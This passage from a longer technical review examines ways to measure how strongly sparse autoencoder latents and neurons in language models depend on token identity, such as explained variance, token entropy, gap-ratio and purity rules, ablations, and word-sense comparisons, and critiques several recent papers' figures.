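Researchers used token means to predict the activations of individual neurons before they applied the idea to SAEs. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write a short explanation of what each neuron in a smaller model responds to. According to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), the smaller model was GPT-2 XL, and another copy of GPT-4 predicted the neuron's activations from the explanation alone. Each explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. One baseline replaced the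 explanation with a lookup table of the neuron's average activation on each token.

When the means and activations come from the same sample, the correlation between them is the square root of the explained variance, so a score of 0.47 corresponds to a correlation of 0.69. Correlations can therefore look more impressive than the variance they represent. Atkinson and Feucht report an average correlation of 0.147 for the explanations of neurons in layer 10, on a mix of strongly activating and random texts, which represents about 2% of the variance.

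The baseline also helped to find neurons that depend on context. According to the contribution notes by Bills and colleagues, comparing neurons with token baselines turned up many non-trivial examples, including neurons for similes. If an explanation predicts a neuron's activations much better than the neuron's token means do, it has captured something about the context.

*Neuron to Graph* (2023) used a lookup table with the maximum activation for each token instead of the mean. It built the table from ten text examples per neuron and predicted zero for unseen tokens. The maximum is a poor choice for measuring explained variance. For the word-in-context latent, it would predict 1 on all 100 occurrences of token 1, including the 50 where the latent is off. The R² would be 1 − 50 / 47.5 = −0.05, slightly worse than predicting the overall mean. *Neuron to Graph* instead measured precision and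 recall for whether a neuron fires, and the same table would have perfect recall and 50% precision. The paper also tested a table that stored the preceding tokens, whose recall increased in deeper layers.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) came closer to the score described here. It looked for neurons that behave similarly in copies of a model trained from different random starting points. These made up only 1.23% of neurons in GPT-2 medium and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. To classify them, the paper ran several hundred automatic tests, each with a yes-or-no label for every position, such as whether the token contains a digit. For each test, it computed

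variance reduction = 1 − [(1 − β)·σ²(no) + β·σ²(yes)] / σ²

where β is the share of positions with the label, σ²(yes) and σ²(no) are the activation variances with and without it, and σ² is the overall variance. This is the same between-to-total ratio with two groups in place of thousands. The bias is then negligible for any single test, although choosing the best of several hundred results adds some back.

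A two-group test also shows what a neuron or latent responds to. In the artificial corpus, the word-class latent scores 1 when the label is "one of tokens 1 to 5" but only 0.11 when it is "token 1". The full score would be 1 but would not identify the class. But somebody has to think of the right label in advance, and a latent for an unusual class of words would score poorly on every test.

The most common type in the paper was the "unigram" neuron, which fires on one specific word or word-piece and almost nothing else. Most unigram neurons were in the first two layers. The paper then repeated the tests with each label shifted by one position to describe the previous token. This uncovered many more neurons that respond to the previous token, most often in layers 4 to 6. The full score can also be computed by grouping positions by the previous token. A latent that scores low when we group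 by the current token and high when we group by the previous one depends on context, but only on that previous token.

### Related measurements from 2024 to 2026

No paper published in 2025 or 2026 appears to apply this score to SAE latents, so there are no reference values for a typical latent and no empirical basis for a cutoff such as 0.5 or 0.8. Recent papers mostly use measures of concentration instead. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) looks at how far one token dominates a latent's strongest activations, and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) uses token entropy. Ma and colleagues use the share of activation that falls on a latent's top 30 tokens.

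The closest recent measurement is of whole activation vectors. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) groups positions by the current token and the task the model is performing, then computes the share of the variance that lies within groups, which is 1 minus the score. Late in a long context this share is small, so task and token together account for most of the variation. But the result for a whole vector is an average over directions, weighted by their variance, and a single latent may read a direction that behaves quite differently.

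Two other variance decompositions are easy to confuse with this one. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a single SAE on the activations from all layers of a model. They treat the layer number as a random variable, weighted by the latent's activation at each layer, so their variance measures how widely a latent is spread over layers. It would be zero for a latent that fires only at layer 5, however strongly its activation depended on the current token.

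They report that the fraction of a latent's variance "explained by individual tokens" is about 1 to 10%. A "token" here is one position in a text, not a vocabulary item, so this figure doesn't show that latents hardly depend on token identity. The formula divides a latent's spread over layers at a single position by its spread over all positions. In the terms used above, this is the within-group share. A low value means that a latent tends to be active at few layers for any given position, but that those layers differ between positions.

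Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, splits the variance of activation vectors just before the final layer of 14 language models. Abrahao groups positions by the next token in the text, which the model is trying to predict, and not by the current one. He also sorts the next tokens into ten categories by the similarity of their mean vectors. This divides the variance into three parts:

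| Part of the variance | Share in 13 models | Share in GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Within the same next token | 79–91% | 69% |
| Between next tokens in the same category | 4–13% | 4% |
| Between categories | 4–12% | 28% |

Abrahao treats GPT-2 XL as a degenerate case because its token means lie almost along a single line. Bias has little effect on any of these figures because each next token occurs at least 50 times, which keeps the chance level below 2%. The shares also stay similar when the number of token types rises from about 500 to about 26,000.

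The paper labels the middle row "token identity", but the next token explains more variance than that row shows. The categories are groups of next tokens, so the last two rows should be added, which gives 9 to 21% in the 13 models. This total still doesn't measure how much the current token explains. A model receives the current token as input but can only estimate the next one, and the same context often allows several continuations. The vector after "New" might be very similar whether the text goes on with "York" or "Zealand". Grouping by the next token would then separate nearly identical vectors and explain little, while grouping by the current token could explain much more.

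## Measuring how concentrated the strongest activations are on a few tokens

Concentration measures describe how many different tokens occur at the positions where a latent fires, often using only the few strongest activations. Variance explained by token identity works in the other direction, measuring how well the token predicts the latent's activation.

### Token entropy

Let Sₜ be the sum of a latent's activations on token t over the chosen examples. Dividing Sₜ by the total over all tokens gives the token's share, pₜ. The token entropy is

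H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

where the sum runs over all tokens with a non-zero share. H is 0 bits if one token receives all the activation, and log₂ n bits if n tokens receive equal shares. Raising 2 to the power H turns the result into an effective number of tokens, so a latent with 3 bits is as spread out as one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens.

For each of the four example latents, all active positions have the same activation, so the table uses all of them. The normalised column shows H divided by log₂ 10, its largest possible value with ten tokens.

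| Latent | Shares of activation | Token entropy (bits) | Normalised entropy | Variance explained by token identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single word | All on token 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Word class | 0.2 on each of tokens 1–5 | 2.32 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Word in context | All on token 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Topic | 0.1 on each of ten tokens | 3.32 | 1 | 0 |

Entropy is the same for the single-word latent and the word-in-context latent, because the 50 positions where token 1 occurs but the latent is off add nothing to any share. It differs between the single-word latent and the word-class latent, although the token completely determines the activation of both. Entropy therefore measures how many tokens a latent responds to, not how much it depends on the current token. In varied text, a value near 0 rules out a pure topic latent, but the latent may still need a particular context. A latent for a large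 class of words can have high entropy.

Dividing entropy by its maximum makes results comparable across vocabularies, but the maximum can be defined in several ways. Lawson and colleagues measured how widely a latent's activation spreads over a model's layers, so they could simply divide by the logarithm of the number of layers. For tokens, the divisor could be the logarithm of the vocabulary size, of the number of distinct tokens in the sample or of the number of examples. The topic latent's 3.32 bits give a normalised entropy of 1 if the maximum is based on ten tokens, but only 0.21 if it is based on a vocabulary of 50,000, so a normalised value is hard to interpret without its divisor.

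The number of examples also affects the measured entropy. Twenty positions contain at most 20 different tokens, so their entropy can't exceed 4.32 bits. Small samples also underestimate entropy on average, because they miss some tokens by chance. For the topic latent, 20 randomly chosen active positions give about 3 bits instead of 3.32.

### Counting positions or a fixed number of tokens

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* counts every active position once, however strong the activation. This makes a large difference for latents with many weak activations. For the "wait" latent from the section on sampling, it raises the entropy from 4.1 to 6.3 bits.

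The paper describes 96 SAEs, trained on layer 7 of GPT-2, that differed only in their random starting point. It compares latents that reappeared in nearly every run with latents that reappeared in almost none. Both groups fell mainly into two ranges of entropy, but their content differed. The reproducible latents ranged from single words and close synonyms to concepts with many possible wordings, while the rarely reproduced ones ranged from punctuation to short fragments of words. A high entropy can therefore come from a concept or from a string of letters that occurs in many tokens.

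Ma and colleagues use a simpler measure for their candidate "reasoning" latents. They rank tokens by the latent's mean activation on them, then compute the share of total activation that falls on the top 30 tokens. They call a latent highly token-dependent if this share exceeds 0.5. Between 30% and 78% of the candidates met this criterion, depending on the model, layer and dataset. The median share ranged from 0.265 in layer 17 of Gemma-3-4B, on a dataset of reasoning problems called s1K, to 0.735 in layer 27 of Gemma-3-12B, on a set of general questions with step-by-step answers.

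The wide range makes it risky to generalise from one dataset. Using a fixed number of tokens can also understate how much a latent depends on the current token. A latent that fires equally on 200 numerals scores only 0.15, even if the token fully determines its activation. Ranking by mean activation can also exclude the word that accounts for most of the activation. Suppose a latent has an activation of 5 on each of 100 occurrences of "wait" and 6 on each of 30 rare tokens that occur once. Without a minimum number of occurrences, the rare tokens fill all 30 places and the score is 0.26, although "wait" accounts for 74% of the activation. Ranking tokens by total activation avoids this.

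### Trained and randomised models

Heap and colleagues used token entropy to look for a difference that the usual SAE quality measures had missed. They trained SAEs on Pythia models, an open family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A method that reveals what a model has learned should give different results for the two. They compared five variants:

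| Variant | Weights inside the model | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Randomised, new embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Random, but fixed for each token |
| Randomised, trained embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Trained |
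| Control | Trained | New random vector at every occurrence |

Heap and colleagues used TopK SAEs with 32 latents active at each position and 64 times as many latents as the activation vector has entries, which is 262,144 latents per layer for Pythia-6.9B. They trained each SAE on 100 million tokens of web text from the RedPajama dataset. They covered every layer of the smaller models, every second layer of Pythia-1B and every fourth layer of Pythia-6.9B. Varying the dictionary size and the number of active latents on Pythia-160M did not change the order of the variants, and training on a billion tokens gave similar patterns for two of the models.

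Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations of 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE. These explanations were scored by "fuzzing", a test in which a language model is given texts with certain tokens marked and uses the explanation to judge whether the marks are in the right places. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores were similar for the trained and randomised models and close to chance for the control.

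Token entropy differed between the trained and randomised models. In trained models it rose with depth, so later layers had fewer latents whose strongest activations were all on the same token. In the randomised models it was generally lower and did not rise with depth. In the control it was high at every layer.

The randomised models differ from the control because each token in a randomised model still starts from its own fixed vector, which the residual stream carries forward. An SAE can therefore find a direction for a single token even though the model has learned nothing about it. In the control, the same token has a different vector each time it appears, so there is no such direction. This makes single-token latents in a trained model poor evidence of learned computation.

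### Individual latents with both scores

For Pythia-6.9B, Heap and colleagues show two randomly sampled latents from each of eight layers, with both scores. Averaging these 16 latents per variant gives:

| Variant | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 | Fuzzing score, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Step 0 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| Randomised, new embeddings | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.87 |
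| Randomised, trained embeddings | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| Control | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

The sample is small, but it shows the same pattern as the full results. In layers 16–28, the trained model's average entropy is about seven times that of the two randomised variants, while the fuzzing scores over all layers are nearly the same.

These entropies must be normalised, because a value of 0.56 in bits or nats would mean that more than half of the activation fell on one token, which is implausible for the control. Dividing by the logarithm of the vocabulary size would explain why the control also stays well below 1, since even a latent that fired at random would fire far more often on common tokens than on rare ones.

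Latent 10065 in layer 0 of the trained model has an entropy of 0.009 and a fuzzing score of 0.961. It fires on "Kre" in names such as Kreber and Kreikas. Its explanation, which describes words starting with "Re", is wrong, so a high fuzzing score doesn't guarantee an accurate explanation. A layer 4 latent for "Black" has an entropy of 0.096 and a fuzzing score of 0.993. Its examples include a novel title, the Black Panthers and a casino advertisement, which suggests it responds to the word in any context.

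Higher entropies are harder to interpret. For example, one layer 16 latent has an entropy of 0.414, a score of 0.957 and an explanation about numbers used as identifiers. If it responded to all numbers, it would be lexical by the definition used here. But its examples come from postal addresses in Austria, Switzerland, Italy and Germany, so it may respond only to numbers in European addresses, and neither the entropy nor the score shows which is true.

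An appendix plots entropy against fuzzing score for every sampled latent in several layers of Pythia-6.9B. In the randomised models, latents with higher entropy tended to have worse explanations. This trend was weaker in the trained model, where some latents had both high entropy and high fuzzing scores. One example is a layer 20 latent for parts of surnames, with an entropy of 0.639 and a fuzzing score of 0.900. In the control, entropy was high, explanations were poor and the two were unrelated.

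Heap and colleagues warn that entropy is not a direct measure of how abstract a latent is. The control's latents, for example, have high entropy but no consistent meaning. High entropy together with a good explanation is better evidence that a latent represents something beyond single words, although a latent for a word class can also have both.

### Gap ratio, lexical purity and complete words

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) look only for the extreme case, latents that respond to a single word and its variants. They analysed 3.9 million latents in public dictionaries for six models. Their main detection method applies three rules to each latent's 20 top-activating tokens.

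The gap ratio is (v₁ − v₂) / v₁, where v₁ and v₂ are the highest and second-highest activation values. It must be at least 0.3, so v₂ can be at most 70% of v₁. Lexical purity is the share of the 20 entries that contain the most frequent token, after merging variants, and must be at least 0.6. The complete-word rule requires the token to start with a word boundary, which in GPT-2's vocabulary is a leading space.

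The table shows how the number of GPT-2 small latents that pass depends on these rules. The last column gives the proportion whose automatic explanation contains the top token.

| Minimum gap | Minimum purity | Complete word | Latents | Relative to one layer | Share of all 12 layers | Explanation contains the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | Not required | 7,171 | 29.2% | 2.4% | 52% |
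| 0.3 | 0.6 | Not required | 4,227 | 17.2% | 1.4% | 61% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | Required | 364 | 1.48% | 0.12% | 64% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | Required | 148 | 0.60% | 0.05% | 81% |

The prevalence figures that Cho and colleagues report are the "relative to one layer" figures, which divide a count over all 12 layers by the 24,576 latents in a single layer. The 12 layers have 294,912 latents in total, so the 364 that pass the standard rules are 0.12% of them. Layer 0 has 331 of the 364, or 1.35% of that layer's latents. Layer 8 has one, whereas Dooms and Wilhelm, using a different test, found that 76% of the latents in that layer respond to a single token.

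The complete-word rule has by far the largest effect, removing 91% of the latents that pass the other two rules. Many of those may be lexical latents for word endings or other fragments. The rule also lets some fragments through, such as " Kre" in " Kreber", because a leading space marks only where a word begins. The count of 364 is therefore better read as the number of word-beginning latents that meet a particular dominance rule than as the number of all single-token latents.

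### Problems with the gap rule

The gap rule may reject steady single-word latents. Heap and colleagues describe a latent in layer 0 of the trained Pythia-6.9B that fires on "Security". Its three strongest examples have activations of 4.375, 4.3125 and 4.3125, all on that word. The gap ratio is (4.375 − 4.3125) / 4.375 = 0.014, which is below the threshold of 0.3, so the latent fails. A latent with one activation of 10 and activations of 5 on all other occurrences would pass, with a gap of 0.5. All four example latents have a gap of 0 because each one always fires at the same strength.

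Whether this happens depends on what the 20 entries are. If they are positions in the text, the two highest values can come from the same word, which causes the problem. If they are 20 different vocabulary items, v₂ is the latent's strongest activation on another item, and the "Security" latent might pass. The definition of purity counts repeated tokens, which suggests positions, but it also merges variants, so it would work with different items too. Defining v₂ as the strongest activation on a different word, after merging variants, would avoid the problem.

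Random activation profiles can easily pass the gap rule, although Cho and colleagues call their thresholds conservative. They simulated random profiles over 20 tokens, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random shares that add up to 1. The 99th percentile of the gap ratio was 0.77, and they point out that their threshold of 0.3 lies well below it. With a threshold this low, about 35% of random profiles from a flat Dirichlet distribution pass. Most of the selection must therefore come from purity and the complete-word rule.

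The count also depends on which stored examples the analysis uses, so anyone repeating the measurement should expect a different number. With a new download of the top examples from Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE latents, the same thresholds gave 219 latents for the top 5 entries, 171 for the top 7 and 164 for the top 10. The count of 364 comes from an older download with 20 entries, and Cho and colleagues say it isn't directly comparable with the others. Some reported purities, such as 0.81 and 0.64, also can't come from 20 equally weighted entries, which would give only multiples of 0.05.

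The paper also reports a mean entropy of 2.23 for single-token latents and 2.28 for the others. This difference is surprisingly small if the entropy measures how activation is divided among words. The figures fit a calculation that treats each of ten entries as a separate item, and so measures how even the activation strengths are. The maximum entropy is then ln 10, or 2.30 nats, and activations that fall from 1 to 0.3 over the ten entries give about 2.2. A latent that fired equally strongly on ten occurrences of the same word would reach this maximum, although its token entropy would be 0.

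### Detecting single-token latents from their decoder direction

For the causal experiments, Cho and colleagues use a different detection method, which needs no activations. They compute the cosine similarity between a latent's decoder direction and every token's embedding, then apply the gap formula to the two highest similarities. A latent counts as single-token if its gap is above the 99th percentile for its layer and its highest similarity exceeds 0.2. The method excludes whitespace and special tokens and does not use purity.

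The two methods partly agree. The GPT-2 latents that passed the activation rules had an average similarity of 0.67 to their top token's embedding, compared with 0.39 for other latents. The decoder direction raised that token's output score more than any other token's for 89% of the latents that passed, compared with 12% of the others. However, GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its input embeddings and output layer, so these two results are closely related.

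A decoder direction describes what a latent adds to the reconstruction, not when it fires. For example, a latent that fires on "bank" only in financial text could still have a decoder direction close to the embedding of "bank". Cho and colleagues checked 2,872 selected latents from LlamaScope, a family of SAEs for Llama models, and found that each fired on its token at least once in 4,096 text sequences. This shows that the token can activate the latent, but not that it always does or that other tokens don't.

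The percentile rule also caps the counts at about 1% of a layer's latents, because only that share can have a gap above the 99th percentile. In a comparison of SAE designs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, six of the eight dictionaries with about 16,000 latents contained 0.92% to 0.99% single-token latents by this method. Cho and colleagues conclude that the activation function makes little difference there, but these figures are so close to the cap that they would look similar even if the designs differed considerably. Only the two lower results, 0.38% and 0.42%, are clearly informative.

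### Differences between SAE families

Under the activation rules, single-token latents are 46 times as prevalent in GemmaScope dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B as in LlamaScope dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B. The models, tokenizers and training data also differ, and Cho and colleagues treat the figure as a rough upper bound on the effect of the SAE family. The gap rule also contributes to the difference. The LlamaScope latents have gap ratios of at most 0.17, so a threshold of 0.3 rejects nearly all of them regardless of what they respond to. Cho and colleagues trace the low LlamaScope count to a conversion step that changed the latents' activation values.

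Decoder alignment gives a much smaller difference. The table shows its results as shares of the whole dictionary, together with results from the ablation experiments described below.

| Model and SAE family | Single-token latents | Share of all latents | Layers with a significant effect | Median change in logit | Token rank recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GemmaScope | 2,626 | 0.62% | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | 71% |
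| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 4,574 | 0.56% | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B, GemmaScope | 3,759 | 0.55% | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B, GemmaScope | 3,206 | 0.75% | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | 2,265 | 0.28% | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LlamaScope | 2,872 | 0.27% | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, LlamaScope | 3,649 | 0.35% | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 96% |

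The share for Gemma-2-9B is now only twice that for Llama-3.1-8B. The decline with model size also nearly disappears. Cho and colleagues report that prevalence falls from 0.47% in Gemma-2-2B to 0.14% in Gemma-2-9B, but here the shares are 0.62% and 0.55%. The 0.47% is also hard to interpret because it is lower than the 0.50% they report for layer 0 of the same model. That would be impossible if both figures came from the same method and the overall count included every layer.

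Layer 0 contains 91% of the single-token latents in GPT-2 but 3% of those in Gemma-2-2B. Some of this difference may come from the methods rather than the models, because the GPT-2 figure is based on the activation rules and the Gemma figure on decoder alignment, which can select at most about 1% of the latents in any layer.

### What happens when single-token latents are removed

Cho and colleagues also tested whether these latents affect the model's output. Wherever a latent was active, they subtracted its contribution (its activation times its decoder direction) from the residual stream and ran the remaining layers. They measured the resulting change in the logit (the raw score before conversion to a probability) of the latent's token. For comparison, they removed other latents with similar activation strength.

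After correcting for the number of tests, removing single-token latents lowered the logit significantly more than removing the comparison latents in 178 of 208 layer conditions. Of the 30 exceptions, 24 are in Gemma-3-1B, the smallest model in these full-depth tests.

This is good evidence that the latents affect the output, but it doesn't show that they are lexical. A model's logits score candidates for the next token. If a latent fires on "Manhattan", the experiment measures the logit for "Manhattan" as the following token, not whether the model still represents the current word. A latent whose decoder direction points towards a token's output direction would raise that token's logit wherever it fired, so removing the latent would lower the logit.

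Because their selection method might itself produce the effect, Cho and colleagues compared the single-token latents with others whose decoder directions were as close as possible to the same embeddings. The single-token latents still had a significantly larger effect in eight of nine conditions. However, close matches were scarce, and the median difference in cosine similarity was 0.18 for GemmaScope and 0.51 for LlamaScope. Even so, the comparison latents in layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B lowered the logit by 1.3 on average, compared with 1.9 for the single-token latents. Alignment with the embedding therefore seems to explain part of the result, but probably not all of it.

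Most of the effects are small. The median change of −0.0024 for GemmaScope on Gemma-2-2B lowers the odds of the token by about 0.2%. For LlamaScope on Llama-3.1-8B, the median change of −0.3744 lowers them by about 31%. On Gemma-2-2B, removing latents in late layers changed the token's logit 13 to 30 times as much as removing them in early layers. Removals in early layers disrupted the following layers more.

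The last column of the table shows how often the token stayed within twice its original rank when Cho and colleagues removed the latent and read a prediction directly from the same layer. They interpret the high rates for LlamaScope as a sign that other latents in that layer can replace the missing one. But LlamaScope on Llama-3.1-8B also has by far the largest median drop in the final logit, about 120 times the drop for LlamaScope on DeepSeek-R1. A latent can therefore look redundant when the prediction is read from its own layer but important when measured by the final logit.

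Comparisons on the same model are more reliable. For 627 pairs of latents tied to the same token in Gemma-2-2B or Gemma-3-1B, removing the BatchTopK latent affected later layers more than removing the GemmaScope latent, which uses JumpReLU. In a more controlled test on layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, with the same dictionary size and 142 matched tokens, removing a JumpReLU latent lowered the token's rank more than removing a TopK latent. This contradicts the explanation that BatchTopK latents have larger effects because they compete for a limited number of active places, which JumpReLU latents don't. Cho and colleagues conclude that the activation function can't explain the differences alone and that other parts of the training recipe probably contribute.

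For TopK dictionaries, the average drop in logit grew from 0.036 to 0.152 as the number of active latents fell from 100 to 25, while JumpReLU dictionaries showed no such trend. GemmaScope and BatchTopK agreed closely on how many later layers a latent affected for 93% of code and mathematics tokens, but for only 29% of function words. Results for one dictionary may therefore not transfer to another, even for the same word in the same model.

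### What the strongest examples leave out

A latent's weaker activations often fall on different tokens or in different contexts than its strongest ones. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a latent whose strongest activations relate to nuclear weapons, while its weaker ones seem to relate to international conflict in general. Another latent appears to represent the Space Shuttle. Some of its weaker activations still relate to spacecraft, but others fall on "shuttle" in a text unrelated to space and on "enterprise" in the name of an aircraft carrier. These weaker activations suggest that the latent, which looks like a topic latent from its strongest examples, also responds to the words themselves.

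Weak activations may also have no visible connection to the strong ones. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a "repetition" latent in GPT-2 small that is active on about 20% of tokens. Its strongest examples are mostly repetitive sequences, such as series of dates or chess moves, but a random sample of its activations looks unrelated and uninterpretable.

The strongest examples also omit occurrences of the word where the latent doesn't fire. Heap and colleagues show a latent in layer 8 of the trained Pythia-6.9B whose three strongest examples all contain "Economic Development", with the activation apparently mostly on "Development". The latent might fire on every "Development", or only on those that follow "Economic". If it fired with constant strength on just 5% of the occurrences of "Development" and on nothing else, its token entropy would still be 0 and its purity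 1, but token identity would explain only about 5% of the variance in its activation.

We can include the weaker activations by computing entropy at several activation cutoffs, as in the section on sampling. To account for occurrences of the latent's main token where the latent is inactive, we can divide the number of active positions on that token by the token's count in the whole sample.

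## Comparing activations on the same word in different contexts

In a same-word comparison, a researcher keeps the word fixed, varies the surrounding text and checks whether the latent's activation changes. The comparison includes every occurrence of the word, even those where the latent stays off, which token entropy ignores. It also requires less text than measuring the variance explained by token identity, because the researcher can collect examples of a few chosen words instead of sampling the whole vocabulary.

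### Consistency within a word and specificity to it

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the tokens that account for most of the latent's total activation, and some comparison words with a similar frequency and part of speech.
2. Collect at least 100 natural occurrences of each word from many different documents.
3. For each word, compute the latent's firing rate and the mean and standard deviation of its activation, counting inactive occurrences as zero.
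4. Compare the words with each other, if possible within the same documents, so that the topics match.

Ten occurrences per word are too few. If a latent fires on all ten, its true firing rate on that word could still be as low as 74% (the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). If it fires on 100 out of 100, the lower limit is 97%.

| Latent | Firing rate on token 1 | Firing rate on other tokens |
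|---|---|---|
| Single word | 100% | 0% |
| Word class | 100% | 44% |
| Word in context | 50% | 0% |
| Topic | 50% | 50% |

A lexical latent must fire consistently on a word and also be specific, meaning that it fires much less on other words. Consistency alone isn't enough because a latent that is active everywhere has a firing rate of 100% on every word. The word-in-context latent shows why specificity alone isn't enough, since it never fires on another word but misses half the occurrences of token 1. Reporting each word separately also helps, because an average can hide differences between words. For example, the word-class latent's 44% is an average of 100% on tokens 2 to 5 and 0% on tokens 6 to 10.

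Ait Hou and Hwa score neurons for each word by multiplying consistency by specificity. Consistency is 1 − CV, where CV is the standard deviation of the neuron's activations on the word divided by their mean. Specificity is Cohen's d, the mean activation on the word minus the mean on other words, divided by the pooled standard deviation. They call the neurons with the highest scores the word's "form detectors". For a latent that fires only on one rare word, a consistency of 0 means that token identity explains about half of the variance in its activations.

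The product of consistency and d can fail for SAE latents, which are zero most of the time. A latent that fires on 10% of a word's occurrences and 50% of other positions has a consistency of −2 and a d of about −0.8. The product is 1.6, higher than the word-class latent's 1.2 on token 1, even though this latent fires less often on the word than elsewhere. The product is also undefined for a perfect single-word latent, because its pooled standard deviation is zero. Comparing the firing rates directly avoids both problems.

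### Words with two meanings

A latent for one meaning of a word looks lexical if the other meanings are rare in the sample, as it also does when measuring variance explained by token identity. A stricter test uses words with two distinct meanings and similar numbers of sentences for each.

Ait Hou and Hwa measure the difference with a sense selectivity index, which is Cohen's d between the two meanings:

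SSI = |mean activation for meaning A − mean activation for meaning B| / pooled standard deviation

They call a neuron sense-selective if its index exceeds 2, and sense-blind if its index is below 0.5 and it is active enough. For a latent that has the same strength whenever it fires, an index of 2 corresponds to firing rates of about 85% for one meaning and 15% for the other. Such a latent with rates of 60% and 40% has an index of 0.41, so it counts as sense-blind even though it doesn't fire on half of the word's occurrences.

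A latent can therefore be sense-blind without being lexical. Suppose token 1 has one meaning in medical text and another elsewhere. The single-word and word-class latents are then sense-blind, while the word-in-context and topic latents are sense-selective. But if both meanings occur equally often in medical text, all four latents are sense-blind. To identify a lexical latent, we also need to check that it fires often on both meanings and rarely on most other words.

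### Separating word form from meaning

Ait Hou and Hwa wanted to know why the same neurons are active for different concepts. Researchers often attribute this to superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons, but the concepts may simply share a word. They therefore compared pairs of sentences in a two-by-two design:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" and "bank", both about money | "bank" (money) and "bank" (river) |
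| Different word | Two synonyms | Two unrelated words |

The sentences come from SemCor, a collection of texts from the 1960s in which people labelled the meanings of words. Ait Hou and Hwa selected 407 words (156 nouns and 251 verbs), with an average of 10.3 sentences per meaning. Suitable synonyms were available for 251 of the 407 words. They tested nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, measuring the cosine similarity between the feed-forward neurons' activations on the two target words.

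In all nine models, pairs that shared only a word were more similar than pairs that shared only a meaning. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for pairs that shared a word and 0.076 for pairs that shared a meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa found the same result for 20 nouns in modern Wikipedia text, in all three models they tested on it.

They summarise the difference with a lexical contribution ratio:

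ratio = (same word only − same meaning only) / (same word and meaning − neither)

If sharing a word adds W to the similarity and sharing a meaning adds M, the ratio is (W − M) / (W + M). A ratio of 0 means word and meaning contribute equally, not that the word contributes nothing. In GPT-2, the ratio falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so W falls from nearly seven times M to less than twice M. The formula assumes the two effects add up. Ait Hou and Hwa report an interaction below 0.04 in every model, but W + M is only about 0.09 for LLaMA-2-70B, so an interaction close to 0.04 would matter there.

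As a baseline, they computed the same ratio from the token embeddings, before any layer had processed them. They reasoned that a higher ratio in the layers would show that the effect doesn't come from the embeddings alone.

| Model | Token embeddings | First layer | Lowest layer value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.713 | 0.735 | 0.290 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.720 | 0.751 | 0.270 |
| BERT | 0.778 | 0.662 | 0.209 |
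| ELECTRA | 0.727 | 0.686 | 0.250 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.891 | 0.913 | 0.288 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.815 | 0.911 | 0.250 |

By this criterion, the evidence mostly suggests that the layers don't amplify the effect of sharing a word. GPT-2 exceeds its baseline only in the first layer, by 0.022, and falls to 0.629 in the second. BERT and ELECTRA, which process text in both directions, never exceed theirs. The simplest explanation is that word identity enters with the embedding and the layers gradually add information about meaning. Even so, sharing a word matters more than sharing a meaning in every layer.

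The baseline is also hard to interpret. An embedding contains no context, so a token has the same vector whatever it means, and a pure measure of word form should give 1. The ratio is lower because synonyms have more similar embeddings than unrelated words. Ait Hou and Hwa also tried replacing "same meaning only" with "neither" in the numerator. This version would give 1 for the embeddings, and it showed a similar trend across layers.

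### Evidence about individual neurons

Of GPT-2's form detectors, 67.3% were sense-blind and 0.1% were sense-selective. With about ten sentences per meaning, a neuron with no real difference between meanings would have an index below 0.5, and so count as sense-blind, only about 72% of the time. The observed share is close to that, so most form detectors' activations probably don't depend on the word's meaning. But fewer than 1% of all neurons were sense-selective, so form detectors may not be unusual. To find out, we would need to know what share of other neurons were sense-blind.

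Ait Hou and Hwa also trained classifiers to predict a word's meaning from groups of neurons. Sense-selective neurons gave 91.1% accuracy, random ones 68.9% and sense-blind ones 41.9%. The difference is exaggerated if they chose the groups using the same sentences. On the 20 Wikipedia nouns, accuracy was 89.8% for the most selective quarter of neurons and 83.6% for sense-blind ones, a much smaller gap. Neurons that look sense-blind individually can therefore carry information about meaning as a group, although some of the 83.6% may come from guessing the more common meaning.

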